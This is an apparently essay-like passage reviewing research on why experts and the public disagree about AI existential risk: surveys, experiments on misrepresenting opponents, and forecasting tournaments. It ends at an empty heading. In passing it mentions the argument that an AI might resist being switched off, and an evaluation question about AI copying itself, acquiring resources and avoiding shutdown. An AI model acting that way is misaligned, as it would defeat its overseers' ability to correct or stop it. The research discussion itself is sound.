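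Unlike the two large surveys, Field's survey of 111 experts measured whether respondents knew the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. Most of those who thought concern was justified must therefore have had some other reason for it. An expert who has never heard of Russell's argument can't have rejected it. Some may have rejected a film-plot version from the news, but Field didn't ask where they got their idea of the risk. Some may also know the argument without its name, since it is easy to see why a robot might resist being switched off halfway through a job.

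Field later took part in longer interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more skeptical than researchers at the leading companies that it would lead to explosive growth. A reporter who quotes only company researchers will give a different picture of expert opinion from one who quotes only university researchers, and both could defend their choice of sources.

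Experts also emphasise different risks from those that dominate the news. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They expected the most severe harm of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyber-attacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Job losses and environmental damage, which fall in the category that dominated the six-country sample of news, are not in the top five. This difference doesn't prove that the coverage is skewed, because the experts were judging how bad things could get, while reporters mostly write about what has already happened.

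In the same study, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% probability of "catastrophic outcomes" by 2030 if business continues as usual. The examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a bad enough stock market crash would meet the second. A summary that left out these examples would make the result sound like Hubinger's estimate with half the time allowed.

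*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported the results of another survey in November 2026. More than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone who favours slowing may put the risk of extinction at 1% and worry mainly about jobs or cyber-attacks, while someone who favours stopping may agree with Yudkowsky. Separate figures for "slow" and "stop" would take little extra space and make it much harder for either side to claim the whole majority.

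## Experiments on misrepresenting an opponent

A news report that counts "slow" and "stop" as one answer can lead an honest critic to misstate what researchers think. Psychologists and linguists have studied similar mistakes in other disputes. Some have tested how well people can describe a view they reject, and others how an audience reacts when a speaker misrepresents such a view. Hoes and Gilardi used headlines about AI, but these studies used subjects such as health care, Brexit and charity, so some of their results may not hold for AI.

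### Describing a view one rejects

Yeomans (2022), in *The straw man effect*, ran an imitation game with Americans who supported or opposed ObamaCare, the 2010 health insurance reform. Each participant described the most common arguments for and against the reform, one side as a member and the other as an imitator, and had an incentive to describe both well. Yeomans used language-processing software to look for biases and blind spots in what they wrote.

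The partisans were not very good at imitating their opponents, or at telling genuine arguments from imitations. The imitations were generally less extreme than the genuine arguments, which is surprising because people usually think of a straw man as an exaggeration. A milder version may even be an iron man. If someone thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and a skeptic describes them as worried that a powerful technology could go wrong, the skeptic has given them a much easier position to defend. The skeptic can still miss the point, for example by replying that every powerful technology can go wrong.

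The game measured the kind of mistaken belief that could later lead an honest critic to attack a straw man. Despite the title, it did not produce straw men in Walton's sense, because the participants described the arguments but did not attack them.

The best-known distortions in the AI dispute exaggerate the opponent's views instead of understating them. Pinker's "perfect omniscience" and Newton's "fake and sucks" are both more extreme than what Alexander and Marcus had said. Incentives may explain the difference, since Yeomans's participants had a reason to be accurate and a columnist has a reason to be vivid. People also probably complain more about extreme distortions than mild ones, which would skew the sample of known cases. But if people who don't know the other side well tend to understate its views, as they did in the health care game, ignorance doesn't explain exaggeration well.

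Yeomans also found that political sophistication improved people's accounts of their own side but not of the other. This may not carry over to AI. A voter can learn a lot about their own party's health policy without hearing the other party's arguments, but a researcher who studies how machines learn from rewards might come across Russell's argument in their work. Still, most of the experts in Field's survey had never heard of instrumental convergence, so technical expertise evidently doesn't guarantee familiarity with the other side's case.

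### Passing as an opponent

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *The Ideological Turing Test*. Their method is named after Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass as human. In the ideological version, which Bryan Caplan proposed in 2011, a person tries to pass as a believer in a view they reject. People have also tried this test on AI risk.

The researchers recruited 600 British people from opposite sides of disputes over veganism, Brexit and Covid-19 vaccines. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated their agreement with the reasons from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them. Ten people from each side rated every reason. An imitation of an opponent's reason passed with a rater from the opponent's side if the rater scored it at least as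 high as that side's average score for its own members' reasons. The table shows ratings from the side whose view each reason expresses.

| Imitators | Side imitated | Mean rating of genuine reasons | Mean rating of imitations | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% |
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% |
| Leavers | Remainers | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% |
| Remainers | Leavers | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% |
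| Vaccine opponents | Vaccine supporters | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% |
| Vaccine supporters | Vaccine opponents | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% |

The average ratings are a better guide than the pass rates, because the pass mark depended on how strongly each side agreed with its own reasons. Non-vegans gave their own side's reasons an average of only 4.49, which was rounded down to 4, so a vegan's imitation passed if a non-vegan neither agreed nor disagreed with it. When Brand and colleagues counted only "agree" and "strongly agree", the vegans' pass rate fell from 71% to 32%. But the averages are also encouraging, since even on vaccines, the worst case, imitations scored only 0.75 points lower than genuine reasons.

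These results may be compatible with Yeomans's. If people make their imitations milder than the genuine arguments, opponents may find them easy to agree with, and an imitation could pass while still misrepresenting the view. Many risk advocates would agree that "terrorists could misuse AI", but so would many skeptics, and writing that sentence would not show that someone understands why a robot might disable its off switch. Agreement with one-line reasons is a better test of whether someone understands the argument for veganism, most of which can fit in one sentence, than of whether they understand an argument with several steps and conditions.

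Before anyone rated the imitations, the researchers also put them all into the first person and removed sarcasm and insults. One participant had imagined an opponent of vaccines as "one of those idiots who thinks they will become magnetic". The raters read, "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me." This editing was reasonable, because the insult would have shown that the writer was imitating an opponent. But it meant the test measured whether people knew their opponents' reasons, not whether they could state them politely. In a public dispute the insults stay in, and opponents may respond to those instead of the reasons.

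People who passed had a better opinion of their opponents. On veganism, under the stricter pass mark, 70% of those who passed rejected the idea that the other side was immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed, but under the relative pass mark the figures were 58% and 56%. Brand and colleagues point out that understanding opponents may make people think better of them, or that people who already think well of their opponents may try harder to imitate them.

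Participants who said they often read about the issue, or often discussed it with people who disagreed, were no more likely to pass the relative test. On veganism, they were less likely to pass the stricter one. Like Yeomans's finding about sophistication, this suggests that spending years in a dispute doesn't guarantee an accurate picture of the other side. Pinker's eight years of argument with risk advocates fit that pattern. However, participants were only estimating their own habits, and some may have counted short, hostile arguments as discussion.

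### Arguing for the other side

In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025), 203 students argued about divisive proposals, such as laws on abortion. Some defended their own view and others the opposite one, either in an anonymous chat with another student or in a written statement. Other participants judged who had the better argument and who was pretending. Students won a bonus only if these judges thought they had the better argument and seemed sincere, so they had a reason to present a view as its real supporters would.

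Students who wrote in defence of the opposite view felt 0.45 standard deviations warmer afterwards towards people who disagreed with them, but this effect was no longer detectable two to six weeks later. Students who debated for the opposite view also grew warmer, and they were the only group with a detectable change in warmth at the follow-up, of 0.37 standard deviations. The opinions of students who argued for the opposite view also moved towards it, and some of that shift lasted.

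The evidence is too weak to conclude that debate has more lasting effects than writing. Gamba and colleagues ran all the debates first and the writing sessions later, rather than randomly assigning students to one or the other. Only 52 students took part in the writing sessions, and about half of them argued the opposite side, so a moderate effect could have lasted without being detected.

The students who convinced the judges changed no more than those who did not. The researchers think preparing and reflecting on the case mattered more than performing it well. If so, a skeptic who spends half an hour writing the case for AI risk may feel friendlier towards risk advocates even if none of them would recognise the argument as their own. The result also makes it a little more likely that charitable people wrote better imitations in Brand's study, rather than that writing good imitations made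 people charitable.

### Do straw men persuade?

George Bizer, Sirel Kozak and Leigh Ann Holterman (2009) ran the best-known experiments on this question. Younis (2026) describes them in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*. Participants read statements by two fictitious candidates for public office and said which they preferred. In one version, a candidate's statement contained a straw man. The researchers told some participants that the election was in their own state and others that it was in a distant one.

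Across all participants, the straw man made no difference. It helped the candidate who used it when the election was far away, but not when it was in the participants' own state. It also worked better on people with a high "need for structure", who like to form an attitude quickly. Bizer and his co-authors concluded that a straw man is more persuasive when people aren't inclined to read carefully. Younis reverses the finding when using it to justify a hypothesis, as if straw men had done worst with uninvolved readers. This seems to be a slip, because Younis's detailed description and later discussion both match the account above.

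Extinction would affect everyone, but how personally relevant people find AI risk depends on whether they expect to be affected. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away is much like a voter reading about a distant state. If the finding carries over, a straw man of the risk advocates will work best on people who already think the danger is remote, and one of the skeptics on people who have given AI little thought. Someone who fears for their job or their children has more reason to read both sides carefully.

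The wording of a straw man also affects how acceptable people find it. Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019) ran three experiments in French on what makes people accept a straw man. In one, participants found a straw man more acceptable when it simply placed two arguments side by side than when it joined them with *puisque*, a word for "since" that signals that the reason comes from someone else. In 2021, the same researchers suggested that such a word alerts people "to the possible presence of misattributed content".

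In an invented example from the AI dispute, a listener who hears "We must close every data centre, since chatbots are about to murder us" may ask who said that about chatbots. The listener is less likely to ask after hearing "We must close every data centre. Chatbots are about to murder us." The effect might be smaller in English than in French, because English speakers also use "since" to introduce their own reasons, which makes it a weaker signal than *puisque*.

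Schumann and colleagues also found a straw man more acceptable when it echoed something the target had said explicitly rather than something merely implied. That could help explain why critics like to attach a distortion to a real quotation. Newton quoted Marcus's words, "wildly overhyped", but also attributed to Marcus's camp a conclusion that Newton admitted was "rarely stated". If the French result applies here, we would expect readers to have been more suspicious of the unstated conclusion than of a distortion of the quoted words. According to Younis, the same researchers found across their studies that people agreed less with speakers who used straw men than with speakers who made comparable fair arguments.

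In *Fallacies and biases*, Seremeta, Flecken and Andone studied straw men in political arguments and distinguished two kinds of ideological bias. Confirmation bias leads people to accept arguments for what they already believe, and disconfirmation bias leads them to reject arguments against it. The researchers tested participants' memory of the arguments, asked them to rate the arguments, and interviewed them to see whether they could identify the fallacy.

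*Fallacies and biases* links both the ideological biases and the effect of the fallacy to deliberate thinking, so careful readers may not be safe. It also distinguishes people's attitude to an argument from their ability to spot its flaws. In this dispute, someone could notice that a columnist has caricatured people who warn about AI risk and still rate the column highly because they like its conclusion. Talisse and Aikin similarly argue that a straw man is especially effective on an audience that already thinks its target is weak.

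### Three experiments on paraphrasing an opponent

Younis compared misrepresentation with both accurate restatement and silence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends accurate restatement in his version of Rapoport's rules, and both he and Rapoport expected it to make a critic more persuasive.

Younis preregistered three experiments, each with 200 participants, and used the same material in all of them. Participants read six dialogues about where to send a donation. In some, for instance, they could choose between a charity with low overheads and one with higher overheads that did more good for the money. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity. Speaker B then did one of three things:

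- restated A's arguments accurately
- misrepresented A's arguments in the same number of words
- left A's arguments unmentioned

B always ended with the same argument for the other charity, so any difference in the ratings must come from the paraphrase. Each participant saw all three kinds of reply, but only one version of each dialogue.

Before the main experiments, 81 other people rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how accurately B had represented A. The misrepresentations averaged 2.54 and the accurate restatements 4.88. People could clearly tell them apart, but 4.88 is less than a point above the "undecided" mark of 4, so the accurate restatements were fair but not exceptionally so.

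The first experiment measured trust in B with six pairs of words, such as dishonest–honest and biased–unbiased. In the second, participants rated how reasonable B's reply was. In the third, they rated how much they agreed with the speakers and how persuasive they found them, and said which charity they would choose for a $1,000 donation. All the scales ran from 1 to 7. An asterisk marks a difference that was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

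| Rating of B's reply | Misrepresentation compared with accurate restatement | Misrepresentation compared with no restatement | Accurate restatement compared with no restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | −0.39* | −0.35* | +0.04 |
| Reasonableness | −0.74* | −0.67* | +0.07 |
| Agreement and persuasion | −0.15 | +0.03 | +0.17 |
| Choice of B's charity | 0.00 | +0.11 | +0.11 |

Misrepresenting A made B seem less trustworthy by about a third of a standard deviation and less reasonable by about half of one. Participants still did not, on the whole, rate the misrepresenting reply as unreasonable. B's reply averaged 4.75 for reasonableness when it left out A's arguments, so the misrepresenting reply averaged about 4.1, close to the middle of the scale.

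Younis had predicted that restating A's arguments accurately would increase trust, but it brought no significant gain over ignoring them. The difference was only 0.04. One possible reason is the modest quality of the restatements. Another, which Younis suggests, is that B restated A's arguments without answering them. Daniel O'Keefe's earlier reviews of persuasion research found that speakers who mention and refute opposing arguments are more credible and persuasive than speakers who give only their own side. Speakers who merely mentioned the opposing arguments had no such advantage.

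Younis also did not find the predicted effect on persuasion. Participants who had just read a misrepresentation were about as likely to agree with B, and to choose B's charity, as those who had read either of the other replies. Younis thinks they may have judged B's argument separately from B's conduct. B's argument for the charity was the same in every condition, and B's unfairness to A did not make it weaker.

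These null results do not rule out small effects in either direction. The 95% intervals for misrepresentation compared with no restatement, calculated from the standard errors, run from about −0.2 to +0.3 for agreement and from about −0.2 to +0.4 for the choice of charity. An effect of a fifth of a point could matter in an election or a vote on AI regulation.

Speaker B misdescribed A's position but never attacked the distorted version, so Younis tested only the first half of a straw man. LeCun and Zador, by contrast, spent most of their article refuting the will to dominate as they had described it. A rebuttal gives the audience an apparent reason to reject the opponent's view, so a complete straw man might persuade more than misrepresentation alone. It might also hurt the speaker more if the audience notices that the rebuttal is beside the point.

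Participants also had A's own words in front of them, a few lines above B's version. Readers of the 2019 Facebook thread could similarly scroll up from LeCun's paraphrase to Russell's comment, but most people who encounter a caricature in a newspaper column or on a podcast can't do this. A version of Younis's experiment in which half the participants read only Speaker B would show how much this matters. If trust in B no longer fell in that group, the loss of trust would depend on the audience having the original.

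Younis avoided political topics because people are more willing to change their minds about a choice between charities than about politics. The AI dispute is more heated. A risk advocate's supporters might punish Speaker B severely for distorting the advocate's view, while skeptics might not mind. The average across both groups could stay the same while the difference between them grew.

Younis's participants were also bystanders, whereas Dennett and Rapoport were thinking mainly about the opponent. Dennett and Rapoport expected that an opponent who hears their own position stated fairly will feel understood and become easier to persuade. The closest example in the AI dispute is perhaps LeCun's summary near the end of the 2019 thread, but nobody in the thread changed sides because of it.

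### Inattentive and informed audiences

Together, these results suggest that speakers have different incentives when they address an inattentive mass audience than when they address an informed one. This is an inference, since none of the experiments compared the two audiences on AI.

Bizer's results suggest that a skeptic with 30 seconds on a television programme may win over some viewers who rarely think about AI by using a straw man. Younis did not test whether the loss of trust depends on noticing the distortion. If it does, the skeptic risks little, because these viewers are unlikely to have heard the original argument. If the skeptic also avoids wording that signals a borrowed claim, few will wonder who made it. A dishonest speaker therefore has something to gain, though probably not much, because the advantage Bizer found disappeared across the whole sample and Younis found none. An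 honest speaker who is short of time could leave out the opponent's view and go straight to their own argument. In Younis's experiments, this was as good for trust as restating the view accurately, and it avoids the risk of misstating it.

Committee staff who have read the skeptics' work will notice if a risk advocate testifies that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change little. Judging by Younis's results, the advocate would lose trust without gaining agreement. Trust matters more on this subject than in a choice between two charities, because a legislator can't check most claims about what a future AI system will do and has to rely on the witness. Younis suggests that a loss of credibility could weaken a speaker's later arguments, though the experiments measured only the immediate reaction. With this audience, an advocate would probably do best to state the opponent's strongest argument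 accurately and then refute it, an approach O'Keefe's reviews support.

An informed audience can still be biased. Delegates at a conference of risk advocates may know the skeptics' arguments well and still enjoy hearing them mocked, so they might not penalize a speaker for distorting them. Seremeta's distinction between rating an argument and spotting its fallacy would explain why.

Speakers on AI seldom reach only one kind of audience, because a broadcast for the general public also reaches specialists. Whether a straw man gains them support therefore depends on the mix of listeners. Suppose, using invented rates, that it wins one supporter for every 50 inattentive listeners and loses one for every 10 informed listeners. With 900 inattentive listeners and 100 informed ones, the speaker gains 18 supporters and loses 10, but with 800 and 200, the speaker gains 16 and loses 20. Nobody has measured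 either rate for arguments about AI.

Some readers learn what an opponent actually said only after a misrepresentation appears. Marcus published his correction the day after Newton's article appeared, so anyone who read both could compare the original words with the paraphrase. A quick reply that quotes the original puts those readers in roughly the position of Younis's participants, who trusted the misrepresenting speaker less, but it doesn't affect people who saw only the first article.

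## Whether better understanding brings agreement

Younis measured how people judge a speaker moments after reading a misrepresentation. Many people in the AI dispute make a much larger claim: they believe straw men have kept the two sides from converging. Convergence here means a measurable narrowing of the gap between the sides' beliefs or probability estimates, not friendlier manners. Their belief implies that the gap would be smaller today if people had represented each other fairly. Examples of straw men can't establish that, because two groups can misquote each other constantly and still disagree for some other reason.

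### What the rival explanations predict

If misunderstanding is the main cause of the gap, opponents who learn to state each other's case should end up with closer estimates.

If the two sides really differ in their forecasts, or in their beliefs about what causes what, most of their disagreement should remain after they understand each other better. But they should find it easier to identify the claims they disagree about, and the disagreement should then narrow when events show whether those claims are true.

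A third possibility is that people have incentives to keep disagreeing, such as an audience, a salary or friends who share their view. If so, better understanding and evidence should do little to change their minds while the incentives last, and those with less to lose should be more likely to change their minds.

All three explanations could be partly true, and they can interact. Few people like to concede a point to someone who has just mocked them, so a caricature can give them a reason to keep disagreeing.

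### The 2022 tournament

Researchers first looked at this question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute held the tournament partly to find out whether people with opposing views would persuade each other, and 169 people took part, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Some participants were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

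AI experts and superforecasters worked together from June to October 2022 and had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. At the end, the median AI expert still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Critics of the tournament attributed the disagreement to misunderstanding. Alexander suspected that many participants hadn't really encountered the arguments about extinction before, perhaps including some of the AI experts, if they were "people who make robot arms or something". Others said discussion had tailed off over the months, or that the experts had spent too much time among people who agreed with them. The institute designed its next project partly to test these objections.

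### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

An adversarial collaboration is joint research in which opponents agree in advance on questions and methods for testing their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes one that the institute ran in April and May 2023 and published the following year. Eleven of the 22 participants were skeptics from the tournament who had put the risk of extinction below 1% and given good reasons, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other 11, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of this group.

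The skeptics first read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive for humanity. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are claims that would change their estimates if settled. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when exchanges on the project's forum became combative. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

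Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start and again at the end.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. Even if better understanding caused all of the narrowing, four fifths of the gap remained. The ratio of the concerned median to the skeptical one fell from 250 to about 170.

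Much of the movement probably had causes other than better understanding. Nearly all of it came from six concerned participants who lowered their estimates. Three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, which would have happened without the project. One had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans arrived. One moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, which changes the kind of disaster expected but not necessarily how bad the future looks. The sixth gave no reason. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. Their median rose slightly while their mean fell.

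The project defined catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year. A future in which machines rule over a few billion comfortable humans wouldn't qualify, although many risk advocates would call it an existential catastrophe. The definition might have exaggerated the disagreement if skeptics doubted only that AI could kill the last survivors. Rosenberg and colleagues checked this by asking about an AI that kills more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median forecasts were closer but still far apart, at 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the skeptics.

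### How well they understood each other

After the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues compared each group's list of its opponents' arguments with the opponents' own list, and found that the lists mostly matched. Both groups listed the arguments that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. Both also listed the arguments that aligning AI with human goals is a difficult technical problem and that competition tempts developers to be careless. One skeptic, apparently writing in the voice of the other side, complained about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

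The lists differ in two important places. Several skeptics argued that 2100 is too early to expect an AI capable of causing extinction, even if one will eventually exist. The concerned group's summary of the skeptics has no heading for this argument, though a few of its members mentioned doubts about rapid economic growth. The concerned group argued that survival also requires many things to go right. A reader of the institute's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, pointed out that the skeptics left this out when they described the concerned position. It directly answers the skeptics' favourite argument, that disaster is improbable because it requires a long chain of conditions, since the same reasoning makes safety improbable if one treats disaster as the normal course of events.

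The researchers judged the match themselves and never asked participants whether their opponents had described them fairly. Some participants complained, unprompted, that the other group had misunderstood them. So the project shows that people could list their opponents' arguments, but not that they could restate them accurately enough for their opponents to accept. Still, that is more than most people in the public dispute have shown. Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group.

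This is evidence against the simple form of the view that the two sides disagree because they misunderstand each other. People who had spent weeks on the other side's case, and could describe it in terms that side would recognise, still gave estimates that differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

### Why the cruxes closed so little of the gap

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on 33 of them, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

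In a hypothetical example of how a question can narrow a disagreement, a risk advocate puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance that evaluators will find these abilities at 60%. A skeptic puts them at 1% and 20%.

- If the evaluators find the abilities, the advocate moves to 30% and the skeptic to 3%. The gap grows from 24 points to 27.
- If they don't, the advocate moves to 17.5% and the skeptic to 0.5%. The gap shrinks to 17.

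An onlooker who thinks the finding is 40% likely expects a gap of 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 17, or 21 points, down from 24. The expected gap shrinks because the two opponents disagree about what the evaluators will find. If they and the onlooker all gave the finding the same probability, the expected gap would still be 24.

Another reason for the small effect is that someone with a very low estimate can't expect to raise it much. A skeptic at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. By the same arithmetic, they can give at most a 0.5% chance to ever reaching the concerned group's 20%. A skeptic who could name a likely event that would persuade them should already be partly persuaded. The failure to find a powerful crux is therefore not a sign of stubbornness. A consistent skeptic may still be able to name an unlikely event that would change their mind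 completely, but can't supply a likely one when an opponent asks.

The two groups also cared about different evidence. Progress in research on aligning AI would inform the concerned participants most, while the skeptics would learn most from new lethal technologies or demonstrations of AI seeking power. Resolving one group's doubts would often not change the other group's views. Answers to several questions common in public debates, including how AI will affect the economy in the next few years, would do little to change either group's views.

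Participants in both groups thought it would be highly informative to learn whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. This could support the incentive explanation, if people want to agree with their friends. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign that something surprising has happened, but the answers are consistent with both explanations.

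### Agreement about powerful AI, disagreement about when and how

The skeptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. So the skeptics' doubts about AI risk didn't depend on AI remaining weak, and neither do Narayanan and Kapoor's.

The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Their forecasts were closer for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, with medians of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. A risk advocate who told these skeptics that AI will be dangerous one day would be refuting a view that most of them didn't hold. One skeptic said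 that for skeptics "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance of most people dying than to a 25% chance.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to differences in general outlook. The skeptics started by observing that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started by observing that less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived. The concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter on the institute's summary thought their position might require this, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain it, while their opponents can point to the record. Another replied that long arguments about the future usually fail, whatever the reason for making them. Nobody tested whether the concerned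 group trusts such arguments on other subjects.

### What three years of evidence did

If the two sides disagree because their forecasts really differ, their beliefs should change once the outcomes are known. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the level of AI progress that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
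|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI, but the superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, underestimated it more. Across all 38 questions, however, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate and that accuracy had no detectable relationship with beliefs about long-term risk. Many of those questions had nothing to do with AI. For example, both groups were far too optimistic about the price of green hydrogen and the growth of carbon capture, and the experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters. Their higher expectations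 of technology made them more accurate about AI but less accurate on these questions. Because the overall result combines all the questions, it doesn't show whether people who were accurate about AI were more worried about it.

The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Because the same people answer questions repeatedly, the panel can directly record whether their views converge.

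In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 for the second time in nine months. On their scale, 7 is the technology of a decade, like credit cards, and 8 is the technology of a century, like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. The superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'.

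The panel is a survey, and its members did not have to explain their views to an opponent. Caricature was also as common as ever in public argument about AI during those nine months. The two groups still moved closer together, presumably because both could see what AI systems had learned to do. This fits the idea that people disagreed partly about the pace of progress, and it is hard to reconcile with a strong claim that misrepresentation prevents convergence. The gap might still have narrowed faster in a debate with less misrepresentation. The panel's experts also aren't chosen for being worried, so they can't represent the 11 concerned participants of 2023.

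People can agree about how much AI will matter and still disagree about how dangerous it is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that superforecasters put the chance of AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050 at 70%, slightly above the experts' 62%. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the published highlights give figures only for experts. Their median estimate of the probability by 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. This 8-point difference is nearly as large as the 2022 gap on catastrophe between the median superforecaster (2.13%) and the median AI expert (12%), so disagreement about how fast AI will progress could by itself have produced most of that gap.

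The forecasting explanation can be tested. If superforecasters now expect powerful AI as early as experts do, and pace was the main thing dividing them, their estimates of catastrophe should have converged too. If those estimates are still several times apart, the groups must disagree about what powerful AI would do once it exists. The 2023 collaboration suggests that they do, because its two groups agreed that powerful AI was coming this century but disagreed enormously about the result. On a milder question, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) similarly found that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable systems would do to the economy, not about how soon such systems will arrive.

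### Taking arguments apart by machine

Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong looked for the points of disagreement without bringing anyone together. In *Why They Disagree*, the paper that reconstructed Andreessen's argument, they used language models to extract arguments about AI from 491 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, released between 2018 and 2026. Two models did each step separately, and a third compared their results and made the final decision. The models broke each argument into a conclusion and premises of five types.

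| Premise type | What it states | Example from the podcast |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | What a term covers or amounts to | Controlling superintelligence for ever is like building a "perpetual safety machine" (Yampolskiy) |
| Factual | What is or was the case | A perpetual motion machine is impossible (Yampolskiy) |
| Forecast | What will be the case | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (LeCun) |
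| Causal | What leads to what | If some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them (LeCun) |
| Evaluative | What is good or bad | Real human company is preferable to an AI companion (Andrew Huberman, a neuroscientist) |

About three quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. The models filled in these premises on the assumption that the speaker was trying to be coherent. Speakers left value judgments unstated most often.

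The models then paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and checked whether the two contradicted each other, meaning that one person could not hold both. They then identified the "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. The table gives the share of root disagreements of each type. The number in brackets is the share one would expect if people disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it.

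| Topic | Pairs compared | Contradictory | Causal | Forecast | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 9,182 | 82.0% | 40.1% (28.6%) | 25.7% (10.7%) | 19.0% (38.6%) |
| Employment | 2,358 | 36.9% | 37.8% (29.0%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 7.5% (33.8%) |
| Human relationships | 1,030 | 25.7% | 42.3% (24.0%) | 10.7% (12.1%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |

People who appear to disagree about existential risk usually do disagree. They differ mainly about causes and forecasts, and much less about the present state of the world than their many factual premises would suggest. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, disagree on seven points, but four of these depend on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up. Their other underlying disagreements are about whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether people's past success in finding countermeasures to new technologies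 is relevant to a disaster that allows no second chance.

On relationships, an optimist and a pessimist don't contradict each other about three times in four. One may say that AI companions reduce loneliness and the other that human company is better, and both can be right. Misunderstanding can therefore cause far more of the quarrels about relationships than about extinction. Value judgments also made up about a third of the disagreements about relationships, compared with an expected quarter, though the sample was too small for that difference to be statistically significant.

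### How far to trust the podcast results

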